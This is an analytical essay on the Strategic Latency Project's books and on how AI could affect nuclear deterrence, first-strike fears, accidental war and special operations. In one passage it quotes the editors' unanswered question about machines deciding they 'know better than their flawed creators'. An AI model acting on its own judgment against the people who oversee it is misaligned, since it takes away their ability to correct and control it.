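Davis counted the four countries that gave up nuclear weapons as part of a general pattern of restraint, while Melley lists them in a footnote as exceptions to the rule that states keep such weapons once they have them. Both can be right, since most of Davis's evidence concerned countries that never built nuclear weapons.

They differ more seriously over norms. Davis had hoped the norms would hold, but Melley thinks they are eroding and gives good examples. The Syrian government and the Islamic State used chemical weapons in war. North Korea killed Kim Jong-un's half brother with the nerve agent VX in Malaysia in 2017, and Russia used another nerve agent, Novichok, in Britain in 2018.

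The project's purpose had changed too. In 2011 Davis had advised governments to leave dangerous potential unused, while the Center for Global Security Research presented the 2021 book as a source of ideas about how SOF could "adapt and succeed". The Blue chapters of 2018 had already begun this shift, and the Pentagon's strategy of the same year, which put competition with China and Russia ahead of counterterrorism, probably pushed the editors further.

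The two aims are compatible for much of what these chapters discuss. Davis never asked armies to give up radar or radios, and a better map on a soldier's tablet does not weaken the Nonproliferation Treaty. Sabotaging a secret weapons program may even help keep a dangerous technology latent. Diplomats also continued to build norms. Melley reports that the United States, Australia and Switzerland were trying to stop governments from spraying fentanyl-type drugs in the name of law enforcement, as Russia had done in the Moscow theater. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted a decision against the practice in December 2021.

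The aims conflict over new technologies that no treaty covers. Davis wanted restraint and openness to reassure rivals, but Blanken and Swintek want units around the world to test new technology in the field, presumably often in secret. A rival that sees American commandos testing a new weapon near its border has a reason to speed up its own work. A government trying to do both would need a rule for deciding which technologies to field, and neither Davis nor Blanken and Swintek offer one.

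### How defense readers responded

Much of the public attention came through people connected with the project. On May 7, 2019, SMA hosted Davis, Gac, Snow, Spain, Giordano and the futurist James Canton in its speaker series for SOCOM. They presented the 2018 volume, which SMA's summary describes as the panelists' own book. Giordano and Spain discussed the subjects of their chapters, and Snow spoke about malicious uses of 3D printing. SOCOM was evidently interested, but the speakers were contributors to the book, and one was on SOCOM's staff. The summary mentions no decision that followed.

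The 2014 launch at the Atlantic Council was similar. Nacht was one of the speakers, and the moderator, Mathew Burrows, had recently left the National Intelligence Council, a partner in the book.

The 2021 book also received warm recommendations. Friberg, a retired warrant officer with 40 years in the Army's Special Forces, called it a "must read" for SOF professionals, though not a quick one. CTOvision, a technology website, described every page of every chapter as easy to understand, which would be unusual for a book with almost 60 writers. Neither review discusses a particular chapter or disagrees with anything, and CTOvision's is largely the official description. The recommendations may have brought the book some readers, but they are not evidence that its arguments are right or that anyone acted on them.

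The August 2018 essay by Blanken and Davis is the project's own account of its findings. They concluded that strategy, culture and institutions determine how a technology will affect security. They also criticized the Pentagon for saying too little about trade-offs in its new defense strategy, because the equipment needed for counterterrorism may differ from that needed for a war with a great power.

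None of the three books seems to have received a substantial independent critical review, perhaps because academic journals seldom review books that a government laboratory publishes itself.

The clearest sign of influence in military education concerns the prototyping idea. In *AFSOC Pathfinding Needs a Doctrinal Foundation*, which won an honorable mention in an Air Force doctrine contest, Gsellman argued in 2023 that Air Force Special Operations Command should test technology for the whole Air Force. He cited the 2020 article by Blanken and colleagues, not the 2021 book. He was also a student in Blanken's department at the Naval Postgraduate School, so the citation is weak evidence of how widely the idea had spread.

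Gsellman's main complaint was that official doctrine did not list innovation among the tasks of special operations forces, even though their commanders kept asking for it. He blamed this gap for a lack of money, staffing problems and unclear goals. So the proposal had not become doctrine as of 2023. The wish to experiment predated the book. Air Force Special Operations Command had adopted "pathfinding" as a goal in 2020, and Blanken and colleagues traced the idea of elite units as laboratories to the political scientist Eliot Cohen in 1978.

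Later military publications address the same problem as the 2021 volume. An NDU Press article (2025) on experimentation by special operations forces uses American support for Ukrainian special forces as an example. *Special Operations Forces Enterprise* (Franck, 2026), a report for the Joint Special Operations University, found that systemic barriers still kept American special operators from making good use of new technology. The problem was therefore real and lasting, but the shared subject is not evidence that the 2021 volume influenced either work.

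### After 2021

CGSR had not published a fourth volume on strategic latency as of December 2025, but it has continued to work on related questions. In November 2025 it published a collection on technology competition, edited by Kimberly Peh and Michael Albertson, and a month later a paper by Emily Ezratty on how adversaries get around American technology restrictions and innovate under them. Some of the project's earlier participants, including Toby Redshaw, Brian Holmes and Tai Ming Cheung, gave talks at the center in 2023. Davis co-wrote a May 2024 paper with Albertson on adapting arms control to new conditions, so he was apparently still interested in restraint.

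Davis also wrote a novel, *Above Scorched Skies*, about what would happen if all the satellites that armies and economies depend on disappeared overnight. The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) describes it as the first novel the laboratory has published. Davis calls it "useful fiction", a phrase he borrows from the writer Peter Singer, and uses it to bring together strategic latency, deterrence and space warfare. Blanken and Swintek count the reliance on satellites among the successes of special operations, but in the novel it is the weakness that drives the plot. This weakness is also a practical concern at the laboratory, and in June 2025 CGSR published a paper by Mary Burkey on how quantum sensors could help forces that have lost GPS.

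## How the project judged artificial intelligence

In 2018 the members of the Strategic Latency Project could not agree on whether artificial intelligence (AI) was strategic. Of the contributors to Davis and Nacht's volume, the futurist James Canton was the most enthusiastic about AI. He wanted US intelligence agencies to use it to search emails, images, location records and financial transactions for early signs of a threat, and eventually to predict what adversaries would do. He warned that secrecy and slow, hierarchical decision-making would leave the agencies behind.

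Canton also correctly forecast that in the near future "we will see AI programming AI". By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. But much of his supporting evidence was poor. He expected IBM's Watson system to move on from cancer care to finance and manufacturing, but IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. He also says in one place that AI systems can read 30 billion documents in three months, and in another that computers are reading that many every hour, which would be about 2,000 times as fast. An intelligence official reading the chapter in 2018 would have had trouble telling which of its forecasts to trust.

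In their introduction, Davis and Nacht were much more skeptical of AI. They judged it by the nuclear standard they had drawn from Pilat's chapter and concluded that it would not qualify as a true strategic weapon. Pilat's chapter doesn't mention AI, so this judgment is the editors' own.

In their closing chapter, the editors report that some contributors ranked AI among the greatest cases of strategic latency, while others doubted that anyone yet had the reliable data AI would need for prediction or for use in combat. The contributors agreed that combining AI with other technologies would produce new military capabilities. The editors give the example of a swarm of AI-controlled vehicles with unconventional weapons, which might give an army unprecedented advantages on the battlefield but still might not match an atomic bomb.

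Davis and Nacht end the book by arguing that latency is about people. They say none of the frightening scenarios their group imagined would occur without identifiable people driving events. This is a fair warning against treating technology as a force of nature, but it applies to every technology in the book and so doesn't help anyone decide about AI. It also fits AI least well, because AI may make some of the decisions itself. The editors raised this problem in their introduction, where they asked what happens when machines decide that they "know better than their flawed creators", but the question goes unanswered in the closing chapter.

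### An enabling technology

In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, Davis (2019) tried to be more precise. He wrote the report for CGSR after a September 2018 workshop and later published a revised version under the same title in *PRISM*, a National Defense University journal.

Davis complained that officials used "AI" as loosely as they used "cyber". He explained that most AI at the time was software for recognizing patterns. Engineers train a neural network, a program loosely modeled on the brain, until it associates certain patterns in the data with the result they want. The network is very good at finding rare items in large amounts of data if somebody knows what to look for.

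Davis called narrow AI, which people build for specific tasks, an enabling technology in science and business rather than a revolutionary one in its own right, because it does little by itself. It makes other things work better, such as a factory, a hospital or a spy satellite that already produces more data than people can examine. He thought general AI, with the full range of human mental abilities, was still a long way off.

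He was less relaxed about war, where he considered AI "loaded with latent military potential". He divided its combat uses into two groups. Battlefield uses affect how armies fight and include self-steering vehicles, war games and the sorting of intelligence. Strategic uses could also affect whether great powers go to war and how far they escalate. His examples were global surveillance, the targeting of nuclear forces, missile defense and cyberattack.

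In the *PRISM* article he defined "strategic" as "extraordinarily consequential actions capable of causing a shift in the balance of power", a definition taken from the laboratory's report on its January 2016 panel of business experts. It suits an enabling technology because it applies to actions. A program that recognizes missile launchers in photographs doesn't shift the balance of power by itself, but an attack that relies on it might.

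The line between strategic and battlefield uses is not very firm. Project Maven was a Pentagon effort to search surveillance data with AI, at first for Islamic State fighters. Davis listed it as a strategic use in his report and as a battlefield use in the article, and described it in nearly the same way in both. Both choices are defensible, since software that finds fighters could later help to find missiles. Davis acknowledged that many tactical improvements could add up to a strategic one. An analyst who wanted to monitor only strategic AI would struggle to decide which programs to ignore.

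### The disarming first strike

Davis's main concern was strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms in fear of a first strike. It depends on each side knowing that it could still retaliate after an attack. His argument that AI could weaken this assurance has four steps:

1. Russia and China keep some of their nuclear missiles on vehicles that move around. AI could combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors quickly enough to find and track them.
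2. Fast, accurate weapons could then destroy most of these missiles before anyone launched them.
3. AI also helps missile defenses to follow incoming warheads and tell them apart from decoys, so the defenses might stop the few missiles that survived.
4. A disarming first strike, meaning an attack that destroys an enemy's means of retaliation, now looks possible. The threatened country responds by hiding its missiles better, building new ones or preparing to launch at the first warning of an attack.

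The fourth step requires only that a rival fears the strike might be feasible. Davis's example is Vladimir Putin's March 2018 announcement of new weapons that he called invincible against any missile defense. Putin presented them as a way to preserve Russia's ability to retaliate.

A country can reasonably fear a first strike even if launching one would be foolish. Suppose it has 100 missiles with one warhead each. A first strike destroys 90, the attacker's missile defenses stop 8 of the remaining 10, and 2 get through. The prospect of two nuclear explosions on its own territory should deter almost any government from attacking. But the threatened country still sees its deterrent shrink from 100 warheads to 2, and has good reason to do something about it.

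### Why Davis expected deterrence to hold

Davis concluded that AI was changing warfare but that the basic calculation behind deterrence remained steady. His best argument resembles the attacker's side of that example. Even with slightly better odds of destroying nearly all of an enemy's weapons, an attacker would still risk catastrophe, and those odds don't indicate what would follow such a war.

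He also stressed that leaders weigh politics as well as capabilities. His example is Pearl Harbor, where the United States knew Japan could attack across the Pacific but misjudged its willingness to take the risk. The example seems to weaken his argument, because Japan attacked a much stronger country despite very bad odds, and a nuclear-armed government might do the same.

Davis's third reason was that nobody would keep a lead for long. China and Russia would eventually have their own surveillance and missile defenses, and he thought a competition that preserved the balance of power could be stabilizing. This is the weakest part of his case. If two countries can each find and destroy the other's missiles, their forces are balanced, but both have a reason to shoot first. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Stability requires weapons that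 can survive an attack, and equally good AI on both sides doesn't guarantee that.

He likewise expected that in regional conflicts AI would help the United States and its allies overcome the missile batteries and other defenses that Russia and China use to keep American forces at a distance, which would strengthen deterrence in Europe and Asia. But he acknowledged that a country losing a conventional war to such technology might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

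Later writers offer better reasons to think that deterrence will hold. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may help deception more than surveillance. It would then act as a "fog of war machine", and a general could never be sure of having found every missile. Davis could have made this argument, because he knew that decoys and camouflage easily fool AI, but he treated this weakness as a danger rather than a source of safety.

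In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, part of a Texas National Security Review roundtable, Horowitz (2026) points out a further practical difficulty. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher across a large country at the same moment, send the locations to its own forces and then wait for their weapons to arrive. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, and in that time a launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour can move 20 kilometers. Submarines are even harder to track, because the number of sensors needed would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI, and because communicating underwater is difficult.

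These objections give strong reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would work. Davis's argument requires only that governments will fear such a strike, and the objections give less reason to doubt that.

### Four ways to start a war by accident

Davis gave more space to accidents than to deliberate attack. One danger is bad data, whether an enemy has corrupted it or it is simply wrong. Because people often can't tell how an AI system reached its answer, they may not notice the bad data until the system has picked the wrong target. He thought a system that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough for research but not for decisions about war.

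Artificial intelligence is especially poorly suited to warning of a nuclear attack. There have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from, so Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones. People may also trust the system too much. In 2003, Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft because they relied on a system that had misidentified the planes. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of an American missile attack and correctly judged it to be a malfunction. Horowitz worries that an officer with a more impressive system might not question it.

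Another danger is that AI could speed up decisions and leave less time for diplomacy. On October 19, 1962, three days into the Cuban missile crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Nine days later the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles. Davis thought that faster decisions might have led to a different outcome. But Horowitz argues that faster warning could help, because detecting a launch sooner gives a leader more time to think about the response.

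Davis also worried about how AI systems would interact. Different agencies and contractors build them for separate purposes, and in a war they would meet allied and enemy systems that nobody had tested them against. He expected some of the results to be impossible to explain. This was a change from the 2018 book, in which he and Nacht traced every bad outcome to identifiable people.

The last danger, a cyberattack on the networks through which leaders control nuclear weapons, may be the most serious of the four. A government that thinks it is about to lose control of its weapons may decide to use them while it can. The matter is not settled, since Jacquelyn Schneider argued on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) that common ideas about cyber operations and nuclear stability are often misguided. Davis listed the possibility without estimating how likely it was, and said his report was meant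 to set an agenda.

Davis disagreed with Canton about prediction. He pointed out that machine learning could not reliably predict sports results or elections, let alone wars, and he expected it to take many years to build an AI system that could provide strategic warning. Canton also expected many early failures, but Davis gave the better advice for an agency deciding how much to rely on such a system.

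### The 2018 tests applied to AI

AI easily passes Tapia-Jimenez's test, which requires at least two kinds of change. It improves what armies can do, for example by sorting surveillance data faster. It changes how they fight, since some drones can now evade defenses and close in on a target by themselves. It brings in new participants, because private companies develop most of the technology. It can alter beliefs, as when a fake video misleads the public during a crisis. It has also given governments a new subject to negotiate. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and Horowitz reports that 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

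AI doesn't match nuclear weapons in destructive power, but it could match them in its effect on world politics. An AI system that made a disarming first strike possible would undo the deterrence that nuclear weapons created, which would be a change on the same scale. Whether AI could have that effect depends on whether Davis's four-step argument is right, and comparing AI with nuclear weapons can't settle that.

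An official using only the easier test would know to watch AI but not which AI to watch, and one using only the stricter test might have stopped watching in 2018. Davis's 2019 definition is more useful than either test because it focuses on particular actions, such as tracking submarines or breaking into command networks.

### The view from 2026

Davis's account of the technology is now more dated than his account of deterrence. The line between narrow and general AI has blurred, since the same language model can now write software, summarize documents and look for security flaws. AI has also progressed much faster than experts expected. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, AI researchers estimated on average that machines would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, but AI was producing original mathematics by 2026.

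Horowitz is reassuring about mobile missiles and submarines, but he concedes that surveillance would become a greater risk to them if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI itself probably has. But better software does not make a battery last longer or a radio signal travel farther underwater, so the obstacles to surveillance at sea are likely to outlast those on land.

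Davis expected AI to help attackers and defenders in cyberspace equally. That now looks too optimistic, at least for the short term, because AI can find software flaws faster than people repair them, and attackers have the advantage until someone installs the repair. This makes his concern about nuclear command more pressing, although flaws in ordinary commercial software are weak evidence about the security of networks that governments build and guard separately.

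Armed forces have meanwhile adopted AI widely. In 2019 Davis reported that the US military was using it for logistics, planning and transportation. In June 2026 the national security website War on the Rocks asked two specialists to revisit their earlier work for *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026), and described AI as increasingly integrated into military systems and processes.

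Like Davis, Lonergan sees AI as a technology that works through other things, and she borrows Horowitz's comparison with electricity. She concludes that its effect on deterrence will vary. An automatic response, for example, makes a threat more believable because nobody can lose their nerve. But deterrence also requires an assurance that a country that complies will not be punished, and a machine that nobody can call off weakens it. Her essay offers propositions for researchers to test, not findings, and Horowitz likewise says there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems.

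Horowitz makes one testable prediction, that the more confident a government is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it should be to take dangerous risks with AI. The United States has missile submarines, so it can keep people in charge of launch decisions. North Korea or Pakistan, with smaller and more vulnerable forces, may be more tempted to automate them. Davis concentrated on the United States, Russia and China, but by this reasoning the worst risks may lie in other countries. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), who introduce the roundtable in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, similarly point out that the classic theory assumed two rivals deterring each other, while the new technologies are spreading to many more states.

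AI as a whole is hard to call latent any longer. By Davis's 2011 definition, latency ends when somebody puts a technology to use, and armies now use AI every day. The 2014 definition, an unexploited potential to shift the balance of power, still fits some applications. The most important would be tracking all of a rival's mobile missiles or submarines, which nobody is known to be able to do. A country that gained this ability would have a strong reason to keep it secret, because its rivals would move and hide their weapons differently as soon as they found out.
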